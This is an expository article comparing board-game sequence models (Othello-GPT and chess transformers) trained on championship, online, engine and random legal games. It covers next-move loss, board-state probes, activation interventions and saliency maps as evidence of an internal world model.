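# Training board-game models on human game records, engine games and random legal games: effects on their world models

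## Games as a test of what a sequence model knows

A sequence model is a neural network that takes in a string of symbols and estimates which symbol comes next. Language models do this with text. Since about 2020, researchers have trained much smaller sequence models on board-game records, chiefly from Othello and chess. These models are trained only on lists of moves, without a picture of the board or a statement of the rules. A model may still develop a world model, meaning internal information about the position and the rules that it uses to predict moves. Who or what played the games partly determines whether it does and how good the world model is. Champions, amateurs, chess engines and programs that pick legal moves at random produce records in the same format but with very different moves.

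Games are useful for testing what a sequence model knows because the moves determine the exact state of the game. In chess, a short program can replay millions of games and work out the contents of all 64 squares, which can then be compared with the model's internal picture of the board. Nobody can write down the exact state of the world behind a newspaper article, so a language model's picture of it can't be marked right or wrong. *Chess-World-Model* (2026), a benchmark of 10 million games, also relies on the fact that moves determine the hidden board.

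"World model" has meant many things, and *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) tries to define the term. It splits a network into two stages, the first turning an input x into internal numbers z = f₁(x) and the second turning z into the output f₂(z). The network contains a world model if some simple function, such as a linear one, recovers a description of the world from z. Further conditions exclude trivial cases. The world model counts as learned only if no equally simple function recovers the same description directly from the input, and as emergent only if the output does not already contain it. It is causal if some aspect of the output depends on it. Accuracy alone is not enough, since a program could predict tic-tac-toe positions perfectly from a lookup table of move sequences, and Li, Viégas and Wattenberg see little use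 in calling such a table a model of the game.

### Othello, chess and their notation

Two players play Othello on an 8×8 board with discs that are black on one side and white on the other. The game starts with two discs of each colour in the four centre squares, each colour on one diagonal, and Black moves first. A legal move places a disc on an empty square so that an unbroken straight line of one or more enemy discs lies between it and another of the player's discs. All enemy discs enclosed this way, in every direction, flip to the player's colour. A player with no legal move passes, and when neither player can move, the one with more discs wins.

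A record of an Othello game lists the squares played but not the discs flipped. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a model, Othello-GPT, on such lists. They gave each of the 60 playable squares its own token; the four centre squares have none because they start out full. In their layout, letters label the rows and numbers the columns, with Black starting on D4 and E5 and White on D5 and E4. If Black opens at C5, the white disc on D5 lies between C5 and E5 and turns black. If White answers at C6, the same disc lies between C6 and E4 and turns white again. D5 has changed colour twice in two moves, though it has no token. It is easy to work out which squares are full, since a square stays full once someone has played there, but working out the colours of the discs requires following every flip.

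In chess, each side has six kinds of piece that move in different ways, so predicting a legal move requires knowing which piece stands where. Standard algebraic notation names the piece and its destination. A game may begin 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3, where N stands for knight and pawns have no letter. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, fed games in this form to a model one character at a time, with a vocabulary of 32 characters. Universal Chess Interface (UCI) notation gives the starting and ending squares instead, so the same moves are written e2e4, e7e5, g1f3. It omits the kind of piece and records castling, a joint move of king and rook, as a move of the king alone. In both notations, fully interpreting a move requires the moves before it.

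### Predicting the next move

Othello-GPT and the chess models discussed here are transformers, the architecture behind most language models. They convert each token into a vector, or list of numbers, and pass it through a stack of layers. Othello-GPT has eight layers and uses vectors of 512 numbers. Each layer updates a token's vector using only that vector and the vectors of earlier tokens. These intermediate vectors are the model's activations. The model uses the activations from the last layer to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

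Training consists of next-move prediction. For a game with tokens y₁ to y_T, the training program starts from random weights and adjusts them step by step to reduce the loss

L = − Σₜ log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

The loss falls when the model puts more probability on the next token in the record. Its formula has no term for the board, the rules or the result of the game.

The first experiments of this kind were meant to produce models that could play. In *The Go Transformer*, Ciolino, Kalin and Noever (2020) trained OpenAI's language model GPT-2 on text records of games by Go champions, hoping it would imitate their style. They then fine-tuned a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on chess games for *The Chess Transformer* (2020).

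In *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021) made chess a test of whether a model's predictions fit the current position, regardless of how well it plays. They trained a 12-layer transformer from scratch on up to 200,000 games from Millionbase, a collection of high-quality chess games, and tested it with prompts in UCI notation. For example, after the moves e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 d2d4 h7h6, they gave the model one more token, f1, where a white bishop stands. The next token should then be a square that this bishop can reach: e2, d3, c4, b5 or a6. Predicting g1 would suggest that the model has tracked the wrong piece on f1, because bishops do not move sideways. Predicting g2 would suggest that it has failed to track the white pawn there.

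When the prompt named the piece that really moved next, the model's top answer was legal 97.7% of the time after training on 200,000 games and 74.0% after training on 15,000. When the prompt named a different movable piece, the rate for the model trained on 200,000 games fell to 91.9%. Toshniwal and colleagues attribute the drop to the training data, because real games consist of meaningful moves and the other movable pieces often had none to make. The kind of game in the training set therefore affects how well a model appears to track the board.

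### Reading the board from activations

Prompts of this sort test a model's output. To examine its internal activations, researchers use a board-state probe, a small classifier that predicts what is on a given square from an activation vector. They run the trained model on a set of games, store its activations and compute the true board after each move. Then they fit the probe to this data, keeping the model's weights fixed, and score it on games not used for fitting.

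A linear probe multiplies the vector x by a single matrix W and turns the resulting scores into probabilities, p = softmax(Wx). For each Othello square, the options are either black, white and empty, or mine, theirs and empty, relative to the player about to move. Karvonen's chess probe has 13 options per square, six kinds of piece in each colour plus empty. A nonlinear probe, p = softmax(W₁ ReLU(W₂x)), adds a middle step that lets the probe do some computation itself. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

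A more powerful probe gives results that are harder to interpret. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) observes that a sufficiently flexible probe with enough training data can learn any task from activations that preserve the whole input. In the extreme case, a board-state probe would replay the game by itself, and its accuracy would be little evidence about the model. Hewitt and Liang measured this problem on English text with control tasks, which give each word an arbitrary label that a probe can only memorise. On real part-of-speech labels, a linear probe scored 97.2% and a nonlinear one 97.3%. On the arbitrary labels, the linear probe scored 71.2% and the nonlinear one 92.8%. They call the gap between the two tasks selectivity, as does a recent survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). It was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5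 for the nonlinear one. However, *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) notes that it is less clear how to build control tasks for properties of whole sentences, and a board position is likewise a property of a whole sequence.

Board-game studies more often compare the trained model with the same network before training, when its weights are random. Probes do surprisingly well on the untrained network, since many squares are empty and even random weights pass on some information about which moves occurred. In Karvonen's chess experiments, probes on the untrained network got about 75% of squares right, so only accuracy above that level can be attributed to training.

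For Othello, Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, sets a stricter baseline that involves no model at all. A classifier receives a summary of the move list, including whether, when and by whom a disc landed on each square, but nobody computes a single flip. It predicts about 80% of squares correctly. Garg treats this as a floor, with a ceiling of 100% because the moves determine the board, and expresses a probe's score as the share of the gap that it closes:

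U = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

When the baseline is 80%, a probe that gets 80% of squares right provides no evidence that the model keeps track of flips, and one that gets 90% right has closed half the gap between the baseline and perfect accuracy.

Even a perfect probe would not show whether the model uses the information the probe finds. Belinkov treats this as the main limitation of probing, because a probe establishes a correlation between activations and a property, and the model's later layers may depend on something else in the same vector. An intervention tests whether the model uses the information by changing the activations during a forward pass and checking whether the output changes to match.

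Li and colleagues changed one Othello square at a time in the model's activations, using gradient descent on the probe's error until the probe classified a white disc as black. They repeated the change through the later layers, because those layers otherwise draw on unaltered activations and partly restore the old board. Then they compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. In chess, Karvonen used vector addition, x′ = x + αp, where p is a direction from the linear probe and α sets the size and sign of the change. To delete White's pawn on c2, the program subtracts the probe's direction for "my pawn" on that square. The game text is unchanged, so it still implies that the pawn is there. If the model relies on the encoded board, it should stop moving that pawn and choose moves that are legal without it.

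### Four sources of games

All of these methods work on any collection of games. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model via Adversarial Sequences*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained chess models on four kinds of games. The Othello experiments compare two kinds, championship games and random legal games. Millionbase is the closest chess counterpart to the Othello championship set in these studies, though not an exact one.

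| Source | Who or what picks the moves | Collections |
|---|---|---|
| Championship or similar level | Strong players trying to win | About 140,000 Othello games (Li and colleagues); 500,000 Millionbase chess games (Balogh and Jelasity) |
| Mixed-skill online | Users of the chess site Lichess | 16 million chess games (Karvonen) |
| Engine | The chess program Stockfish as White, engines of varying strength as Black | 8 million chess games (Balogh and Jelasity) |
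| Random legal | A program with no strategy | 20 million Othello training games (Li and colleagues); sets of 500,000, 2 million and 10 million chess games (Balogh and Jelasity) |

The position from the bishop example shows how the sources of games differ. After six plies (a ply is one move by one player), White has 36 legal moves. Black's last move, a pawn push near the edge of the board, left the black pawn on e5 under attack from White's pawn on d4. In the game that Toshniwal and colleagues use, White replied f1b5, an ordinary developing move of a kind common in expert games.

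The other sources would probably continue differently. Some Lichess players would notice that d4e5 wins a pawn, because if Black's knight takes back, White's knight captures it. Others would play b1c3 or h2h3 out of habit. A large enough collection of games would contain all of these replies, roughly as often as people choose them. Stockfish would most likely take the pawn nearly every time. A random program gives each of the 36 moves the same chance, including f1a6, which puts the bishop where a pawn can take it without loss. Random play would also hardly ever produce this opening. The probability of these six plies in this order is about one in 290 million, so the source affects which positions a model is trained on as well as how they continue.

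The question is whether training on random legal games or on human games gives a better world model. Only the rules shape random legal games. Human games also reflect the players' plans, habits and mistakes, from which a model might learn about the players, such as how strong they are.

One model can be better than another on several measures. Square accuracy is the share of all squares that a probe gets right, and piece accuracy leaves out the empty squares, which are easy. The legal-move rate is the share of positions in which the model's chosen move is legal. Balogh and Jelasity ask for soundness, which is much stricter. A model is sound if, for every legal move sequence s that has a legal continuation, its choice m(s) belongs to W(s), the set of legal continuations of s. A model can have a legal-move rate of 99% on one test set and still be unsound, because a single illegal choice after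 any legal sequence, however odd, refutes soundness.

The difference in dataset size also complicates the comparison. Li and colleagues trained one model on roughly 112,000 championship games, after setting aside a fifth of the collection for validation, and another on 20 million random games. If the model trained on random games represents the board more accurately, the cause could be the absence of strategy or the larger number of games, nearly 180 times as many.

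## What next-move prediction rewards under each kind of game

The rules of chess are the same in champions' games, Stockfish games and random games, but knowing them lowers the training loss by very different amounts because the loss depends on how often each move appears in the records. This difference would remain even if the collections were the same size.

### The distribution that minimises the loss

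Suppose that a sequence of moves s has just occurred. Let P(a | s) be the probability that the next move in the data is a, and Q(a | s) the probability that the model gives to a. The average loss at this point is

−Σₐ P(a | s) ln Q(a | s) = H(P) + KL(P ‖ Q).

The entropy H(P) = −Σ P ln P measures how unpredictable the data are, and no model can reduce it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P ln(P/Q) is never negative, and it is zero only when Q equals P. Training can therefore reduce only the divergence, by moving the model's probabilities towards the move frequencies in the data. Both terms are in nats because the logarithms are natural.

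If a program picks evenly among the legal moves, P is 1/K for each of the K legal moves and zero for all others. A model that knows which moves are legal then has nothing more to learn. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) uses this target to score models trained on random games of Othello and several variants. The score is α = 1 − KL(P ‖ Q)/KL(P ‖ U), where U is uniform over the whole vocabulary of moves, so blind guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 1. A model trained on 20 million random games of ordinary Othello scored 0.995, which leaves almost no avoidable loss.

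In human and engine games, most of the probability falls on a few moves. Balogh and Jelasity report per-token perplexities for their chess models of about 5.8 for the largest set of random games, 2.4 for Stockfish games and 2.2 for Lichess games. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss, and can be read as the number of equally likely options. A move in their notation usually takes two tokens, so squaring these figures gives roughly 33 equally likely moves in random games, between five and six in Stockfish games and just under five in Lichess games.

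### A worked example

In a chess position with 30 legal moves, a random program plays each move with probability 1/30. Human players might choose one move half the time, four others 10% of the time each, and the remaining 25 moves 0.4% of the time each.

Suppose a model assigns the right probabilities to the five popular moves but cannot distinguish the other 25 legal moves from 75 illegal ones. Its best prediction spreads the total probability of those 25 evenly over all 100.

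| Moves | Human games: true probability of each | Human games: model's probability | Random games: true probability of each | Random games: model's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most popular move | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| 4 other popular moves | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| 25 unpopular legal moves | 0.004 | 0.001 | 0.033 | 0.008 |
| 75 illegal moves | 0 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.008 |

The model gives each unpopular legal move a quarter of the probability it should have, which adds ln 4 to the loss whenever one of them is played. In human games this happens on 10% of moves, so the error raises the average loss by 0.1 × ln 4, or about 0.14 nats. In random games it happens on 25 of every 30 moves, so the same error raises the average loss by 25/30 × ln 4, or about 1.16 nats, which is more than eight times as much.

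The legal-move rate would not show the gap in either case, because the model's top choice is one of the five moves it knows. But a program that sampled moves from the model's probabilities would play an illegal move 7.5% of the time if the model was trained on human games and 62.5% of the time if it was trained on random games. The model trained on random games therefore has much more to gain from learning the rules.

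Balogh and Jelasity make the stronger claim that next-token training on high-quality games does not allow a model to distinguish illegal moves from strategically bad ones. In the example, the loss does distinguish them, but only by the difference between 0.004 and zero. Their claim does hold for legal moves that nobody in the collection ever plays. In the LessWrong discussion *large language models learn to represent the world*, one participant observes that no number of top-level Othello games can rule out a version of the rules in which one particular stupid move is illegal. One reply is that a person who watched a thousand such games would probably still infer the right rules, because people have expectations about what the rules of games are like. The loss alone does not determine whether a transformer favours simple rules in the same way.

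Small probabilities also complicate measurement. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) counts a move as accepted only if the model gives it a probability above a threshold, set at 0.01 in the main tests. A model that matched the human frequencies in the example perfectly would appear to reject 25 of the 30 legal moves, while one that matched the random frequencies would accept all 30. A low score can therefore result from either accurate imitation of human players or ignorance of the rules.

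### Why models learn slowly from rare moves

The model gives each move a score, then converts the scores into probabilities. Training changes these scores, and the derivative of the average loss with respect to a move's score is Q(a | s) − P(a | s). For an unpopular legal move in the example, this derivative is −0.003 under human play and −0.025 under random play, so the average gradient moving the model towards the correct probability is about eight times weaker in human games.

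The training signal is also irregular, because each record contains only one move per position. An unpopular move appears once in 250 visits to the position under human play and once in 30 under random play. Seeing all 30 legal moves would take about 950 visits on average under human play and 120 under random play.

Few positions recur often after the opening, so a model has to generalize from one position to another. It can learn many of the rules this way. For example, it can learn from good bishop moves that bishops move diagonally, and this also holds for bad moves. Generalizing helps less with rules that matter mainly for moves people avoid. A pawn that reaches the last rank can become a queen, rook, bishop or knight, and a random program picks each a quarter of the time, but human players nearly always choose the queen.

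Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, tested what happens when a model gets few examples of a rule. They trained chess models on Lichess games between players rated at least 1,500. The side to move was in check in about 7% of positions. At those positions, they removed a chosen share of the next moves from the loss but left every move in the input. They then added up the probability each model gave to legal escapes and to moves that leave the king in check, and measured the share that went to legal escapes.

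Models with 9.7 million parameters trained with only 10% of the in-check targets reached a share of 0.70 only after their loss on other positions had fallen a further 0.40 nats. Removing the same number of targets at random caused no such delay. Keeping every in-check target at a tenth of the usual weight had the same effect as keeping a tenth of them at full weight. Rarity therefore acts like a low weight in the loss, as the formula implies.

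Other positions made up for some of the missing examples. In Marosi and Antal's account, keeping a fraction f of the targets multiplies the odds of a legal escape at a position by (f + τ)/(1 + τ), where τ is what the model learns from the rest of the data. They estimated τ at about 0.15 early in training and 0.015 later. With f = 0.1, the factor falls from 0.22 to 0.11, so the other data help less as the model improves.

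A larger model, with 64 million parameters and no in-check targets, gave 48% of its probability to moves that were illegal only because of the check, compared with 2% for the fully trained model. When there were several legal replies, the one it rated highest was the move actually played 64% of the time, compared with 68% for the fully trained model. It had therefore learned almost as much about which replies people prefer, despite often ignoring the check. The experiment supports the mechanism but does not measure how large the effect is in ordinary human data, because it removes targets from one kind of position, whereas human games contain too few unpopular moves in every position.

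Training on examples of one part of a rule also does not necessarily help a model with another part. Marosi and Antal further trained a model that had learned from games without checks, using 3,072 replies to knight checks, which cannot be blocked. The probability it gave to legal moves rose from 0.57 to 0.90 at other knight checks but fell from 0.39 to 0.35 where blocking was the only legal reply.

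The order in which models learn is consistent with this. The chess transformer in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) first learned to produce a single legal move, on familiar boards and then on unfamiliar ones. It gave high probability to all the legal moves only later.

Vafa and colleagues found a similar contrast outside games, in models trained on directions through Manhattan. One model learned from 2.9 million shortest paths between intersections and another from 91 million random walks. When the researchers replaced each proposed turn with a random legal one 10% of the time, the model trained on shortest paths completed 8% of its routes validly, while the model trained on random walks completed all of them. The amount of training data probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because a third model, trained on 31 million slightly varied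 shortest paths, completed only 3% of its routes validly.

### Weak moves, corrupted records and different players

People may call a collection of games noisy because the players make weak moves, the records contain errors, or the players differ from one another. These three kinds of noise have different effects on what a model can learn about the rules.

A weak but legal move is a correct example of the rules, and it is often useful because it shows a move that stronger players would avoid. If the players in the worked example chose at random one time in ten, the extra loss from not knowing the unpopular moves would rise from 0.14 to 0.24 nats. Random legal games are the extreme case, because every move is chosen at random.

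One wrong entry in a game record can make many later moves look illegal. Suppose White plays g1f3 but the move is recorded as g1h3. The false entry is legal, but when the knight later moves from f3, the record shows a piece leaving an empty square. A model trained on enough such records would learn to give illegal moves some probability.

Balogh and Jelasity's collections contain only legal sequences, but about 70% of the human games from Lichess and 94% of those from Millionbase end before the rules require it, usually just after a blunder. These records have an end-of-game token where play could have continued, because a player resigned, the players agreed a draw or, occasionally, a player ran out of time.

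Variation between players involves no error either. If k stands for a type of player, the best prediction is

P(a | s) = Σₖ P(k | s) P(a | s, k),

an average over types, weighted by how likely each type is to have produced the game so far. Earlier moves therefore help predict later ones even when the position is already known, which gives a model a reason to estimate skill. Chawla and colleagues use the same kind of formula for mixtures of rules. They trained a model on ordinary Othello together with a variant that flips only the outermost two enclosed discs, and found that its later layers encoded the probability of each game with about 90% accuracy.

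Researchers can change the weights in this average without altering any record. *Chessformer* (2026) did this for its human-prediction models because their Lichess data contained too many low-rated games. It divided the data into chunks of 20,000 games, sorted each chunk by skill and kept at most 10 games per skill level. This makes the typical player in the data stronger, so it also changes which legal moves are rare.

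### Two ways to draw a random game

"Random legal games" can mean two different distributions. A program can choose uniformly among the legal moves at each turn, or it can choose uniformly among all possible finished games. The second method is leaf sampling, since finished games are the leaves of the game tree, the tree of all legal move sequences. In leaf sampling, the probability of a move is the number of finished games that can follow it divided by the number that can follow the current position.

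The two methods already differ at White's first move in Othello. After Black opens at C5, White can answer at C4, C6 or E6. Black then has five legal moves after C4 or E6, and four after C6. If the game ended after Black's second move, 14 finished games would follow C5. Leaf sampling would choose C6 with probability 4/14, or 29%, and C4 and E6 with probability 5/14, or 36%, each. Choosing evenly at each ply would give each reply a probability of 33%.

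In full games, leaf sampling would favour moves that leave many continuations open, so a model would have something to learn besides legality. Exact leaf sampling is also hard, because a program would need to know how many finished games follow each move.

Li and colleagues write that they produced their random Othello games by uniformly sampling leaves of the game tree. Nanda, in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, says instead that each game was made by choosing uniformly at random among the legal moves at each turn. Nanda's description is probably the correct one, though the evidence is indirect. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) reports that Othello-GPT gives each of K legal moves a probability of 1/K, whereas a model trained on uniformly sampled leaves should learn uneven probabilities.

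Filtering can also skew the distribution of moves in random games. Balogh and Jelasity drop chess games longer than 150 plies, and all their remaining random games end by the rules, for instance in checkmate or stalemate. Even if the program chose evenly among the legal moves at each ply, moves that make an early end more likely would be overrepresented in the games that remain.

### Training on all the legal moves at once

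The training objective can also push a model to learn unpopular moves, even when the records do not. Balogh and Jelasity also train models with an objective they call the probability distribution objective. A program works out every legal continuation at each step, and the model learns to give them all equal probability instead of predicting the token in the record.

Because their moves consist of separate tokens, the distribution is even at each token and not over whole moves. In the position from the earlier bishop example, White's 36 legal moves belong to 13 pieces. The target gives each piece's starting square a probability of 1/13, then divides that evenly among the piece's destinations. The rook on h1 can move only to g1, so h1g1 gets 1/13, or 7.7%. The bishop on f1 has five destinations, so each of its moves gets 1/65, or 1.5%. A program choosing evenly among whole moves would give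 every move 1/36, or 2.8%.

Applied to human games, this objective removes the players' preferences from the targets. The popular reply f1b5 and the blunder f1a6 get the same probability, so failing to recognise an unpopular legal move raises the loss about as much as it would in random games. Each time a position appears, the targets also include every legal continuation, not only the one the player chose. Perplexity on Lichess games rises from 2.2 to 5.9 per token, because the model no longer predicts which moves people prefer. Estimating a player's skill also no longer reduces the loss, since the targets are the same for strong and weak players.

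The objective changes where the model's knowledge of the rules comes from, because a program that implements them supplies the answers. The players still determine which positions the model sees. It learns that f1a6 is legal, but it isn't trained on the positions that follow unless someone played that move in one of the collected games.

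## Othello: championship games against random legal games

In Othello, the main comparison of human games with random legal games comes from Li and colleagues, who trained the same 8-layer network separately on each kind. The network trained on random games chose legal moves far more often than the one trained on championship games, and probes recovered the board from it more accurately, but it had also learned from far more games.

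Earlier in 2022, *Word Play for Playing Othello (Reverses)* described a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on human Othello games. The longest game it generated reached 43 of 60 moves before an illegal one. GPT-3, without access to the game archive, reached move 27. The study had no comparison model trained on random games, so it could not show whether training on human games made the rules harder to learn.

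### How often each model chooses an illegal move

Li and colleagues took their championship games from two online archives, one with 7,605 games and the other with 132,921. For validation, they generated about 3.8 million random games beyond those used in training. The network received no information about which squares are neighbours, so it had to learn the board's layout from the order of moves.

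Across all positions in the held-out games, the championship model's most probable move was illegal 5.17% of the time, and the random-game model's was illegal 0.01% of the time. An untrained network chose an illegal move 93.29% of the time. A full game involves 59 predictions, so the championship model makes about three illegal choices per game, and the random-game model makes about one every 170 games.

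A model could in principle get such results by memorising games. To test this, Li and colleagues trained another model on 20 million random games, none of which began with C5, one of Black's four possible opening moves, which removed a quarter of the game tree. The new model's error rate was still only 0.02% on test sequences that were absent from its training data. Its training games may have reached some of the same boards by another route, but the input contains only moves, so the model could not have looked those boards up.

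The test rules out pure memorisation only for the model trained on random games. Championship games share many openings, so a model trained on them could get some early moves right by recalling common sequences. Li and colleagues did not run a similar test on the championship model.

Checking only the top move is also a lenient test, even for the random-game model, because that move can be legal while the model still gives noticeable probability to illegal ones. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) measured the total probability this model gives to illegal moves, averaged over 1,000 games. The total was low for most of the game but reached 7.1% at move 58, near the end.

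### Reading the board from the two models

Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Always guessing "empty" is right about half the time. The lowest error for linear probes in any layer was 23.6% for the championship model and 20.4% for the random-game model, only a little better than the 26.7% for the untrained network.

Nonlinear probes did much better on the trained models but hardly better on the untrained one:

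| Layer probed | Error in untrained network | Error in championship model | Error in random-game model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.5% | 12.8% | 11.3% |
| 2 | 25.4% | 10.3% | 7.5% |
| 3 | 25.5% | 9.5% | 4.8% |
| 4 | 25.8% | 9.4% | 3.4% |
| 5 | 26.0% | 9.8% | 2.4% |
| 6 | 26.2% | 10.5% | 1.8% |
| 7 | 26.2% | 11.4% | 1.7% |
| 8 | 26.4% | 12.4% | 4.6% |

At the best layer, the probe gets about six of the 64 squares wrong in the championship model and about one in the random-game model. Garg's baseline, which uses the move list without computing any flips, gets about 80% of squares right. If that figure holds for both kinds of game, the probe makes about 53% fewer errors than the baseline on the championship model and about 92% fewer on the random-game model. The championship model therefore seems to track some flips, but far from all.

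Chance in fitting the probes does not explain the difference. Li and colleagues repeated the probing with 100 random seeds, and the standard deviations were at most 0.1 percentage points. These repeats do not measure how much two championship models would differ if they were trained from different starting weights.

The two models also differ in which layer gives the most accurate probe of the board. The probe's error falls until layer 7 in the random-game model, but only until layer 4 in the championship model, after which it rises. These results fit two explanations. The later layers of the championship model may replace information about the board with information about which moves strong players prefer, or the model may have had too few games to learn the later steps of the calculation.

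### Coding squares as mine or theirs

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that the random-game model represents discs as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("theirs"), rather than as black or white. This explains the failure of linear probes on that model more simply than the initial suggestion that the models store the board in a complicated, nonlinear form.

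Coding each disc as mine or theirs suits the task because the model predicts the moves of both players, and this coding makes the rule for a legal move the same for Black and White.

It also explains why a linear probe for colour fails. Let m be +1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. If +1 stands for black and −1 for white, the disc's colour is

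c = m × t.

For a disc that stays black, m is +1 before Black's move and −1 after it, so the value that the model stores changes sign every ply. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of m and t, but no weighted sum gives the right colour for all four combinations of their values. A nonlinear probe can compute the colour from the two values, which is probably how Li and colleagues' nonlinear probes succeeded.

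When squares were labelled "mine" and "theirs", Nanda and colleagues' linear probe got 99.6% of them right at the best layer. With the labels "black" and "white", the best linear probe got 75.0% right and the best nonlinear probe 98.7%. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained their own model on random games and found almost the same pattern. Accuracy for "mine" and "theirs" rose from 90.8% in the first layer to 99.5% in the sixth, while accuracy for "black" and "white" never exceeded 75.8%.

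Nanda and colleagues also found some of the steps the model uses to work out the board. Some attention heads, the parts of a transformer that bring in information from earlier tokens, attend only to the current player's moves, and others only to the opponent's. The first layer's heads pass on which squares have been played, and a probe applied immediately after them can tell empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy. Linear probes can also read which discs the latest move flipped.

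No published study appears to have tried mine-or-theirs probes on the championship model. Nanda and colleagues used only the random-game model, and Li and colleagues' linear probes for the championship model used black-or-white labels. Those probes' 23.6% error is no evidence that the championship model lacks a linear representation of the board, since linear probes with the same labels did almost as badly on the random-game model. The nonlinear probes' 9.4% error is more informative, but better labels might lower it too.

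### Changing the encoded board

The main evidence that Othello-GPT uses its encoded board comes from interventions. Li and colleagues prepared 2,000 cases, each of which changes one disc. Legal play can reach the altered board in 1,000 of them. After each change, they took the model's N most probable moves, where N is the number of legal moves on the altered board. They counted every illegal move on this list and every legal move missing from it as an error.

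Without an intervention, the model's predictions averaged 2.68 errors on the reachable boards and 2.59 on the unreachable ones, because they still fitted the original board. With the intervention, the averages fell to 0.12 and 0.06. The success on unreachable boards is especially strong evidence, because the model could not have learned the right answers from similar positions in training.

These results appear to concern only the random-game model. Li and colleagues do not name the model beside their main figures, but they use the random-game model in their illustrated example and in their explanation of the error measure. They also intervened on the championship model to draw maps of its predictions, but they report no error counts for it.

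Their error measure would need changes to suit the championship model. It assumes that the N most probable moves should be the N legal ones, which is right for a model that gives every legal move the same probability. But a model of expert play gives very little probability to legal moves that experts avoid, so some of these could rank below illegal moves even if the intervention had worked. A fairer test would compare the model's predictions after an intervention with its predictions in real games that reach the altered board.

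Nanda and colleagues replaced Li and colleagues' gradient descent with simple addition. To turn an opponent's disc into the current player's, they added the probe's "mine" direction to the activations at every layer. This reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, a result similar to the original method's. Adding the "empty" direction to erase a disc reduced the average from 2.73 to 0.02.

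However, the model may use more than the encoded board. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board. Late in the game, most squares are full and an empty square is more likely to be a legal move, so a simpler rule may often be enough. Interventions still reduced the errors from 1.99 to 0.11 in these positions, which suggests that the model combines several methods.

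A model may also represent the board without using that representation to predict moves. Hazineh and colleagues trained networks of different sizes on random games and found a linear representation of the board even in models with one layer. Changing this representation shifted predictions as expected in a model with four layers and one attention head per layer, but not in the one-layer models. The smallest one-layer model still chose legal moves about 95% of the time.

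The championship model also chooses legal moves about 95% of the time, though in a different kind of game. This rate, even together with a partly readable board, is therefore weak evidence that the model relies on its board. An intervention test could show whether it does.

### Latent saliency maps

Li and colleagues also used interventions to find out which squares matter to a particular prediction. They call the result a latent saliency map. "Latent" refers to the internal activations, and "saliency" to how much each square matters. To make a map for a move, they first record the probability p₀ that the model gives it. They then change the encoded disc on one square s, record the new probability pₛ, and compute

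Sₛ = p₀ − pₛ.

A high value means that changing the disc on that square makes the move less likely. The calculation is repeated for the other squares, the board's average is subtracted from each value, and each square is coloured by the result.

Black's opening move C5 illustrates the map that a perfect model of random play would produce before the average is subtracted. Black has four legal moves, so p₀ is 1/4. C5 is legal because it encloses the white disc on D5 between itself and the black disc on E5.

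| Disc changed | Black's legal moves afterwards | Probability of C5 | Saliency |
|---|---|---|---|
| D5, white to black | C5 is illegal | 0 | 0.25 |
| E5, black to white | C5 is illegal | 0 | 0.25 |
| D4, black to white | C3, C5, E3 | 0.33 | −0.08 |
| E4, white to black | C5, C6, D6 | 0.33 | −0.08 |

The two discs that make C5 legal stand out. The other two matter slightly, because they change how many moves share the probability.

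In the published saliency maps of the random-game model, the squares that make the move legal have high values, and in almost all cases the other squares have lower ones. In the maps of the championship model, the squares needed for legality usually have high values too, but so do many others. Li and colleagues attribute this to strategy, because expert moves depend on features of the whole board.

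That is plausible, because if changing a distant disc makes another move more attractive, a model of expert play should give less probability to its first choice, even though that choice is still legal. But the wider pattern could also come from the method. The interventions rely on probes, and the championship model's probes make more than five times as many errors, so a change meant for one square may disturb information about others. Li and colleagues show only example maps, so it is hard to tell how much of the pattern reflects strategy. One could test this by changing the highlighted squares and seeing whether a strong Othello program chooses a different move.

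The maps also miss some of the squares that matter to legality. Suppose a move encloses a line of three enemy discs. If the middle disc changes colour, the move is still legal, because it encloses the nearest disc between itself and the middle one. Only the nearest enemy disc and the player's own disc at the far end are essential. A move that encloses discs in two directions stays legal if only one line is broken, so the map may highlight neither line. Li and colleagues acknowledge both limits.

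If the maps reflect strategy, the championship model's predictions depend on more of the board than the random-game model's do. Yet the board can be recovered less accurately from the championship model with probes. Both could be true if expert play makes the board more useful for predicting moves but the model had too few games to learn to track it well.

### Later studies mostly use random games

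Most later work on how Othello-GPT calculates its moves leaves out the championship model. One practical reason is that every legal move is equally likely in random games, so researchers know exactly which predictions a mechanism should produce.

Singh and colleagues looked for neurons in the random-game model that follow simple rules about the board. They fitted a small decision tree to each neuron to predict its activation from the contents of the squares and the latest move and flips. The trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5. Some of these neurons respond when a particular diagonal makes a move legal.

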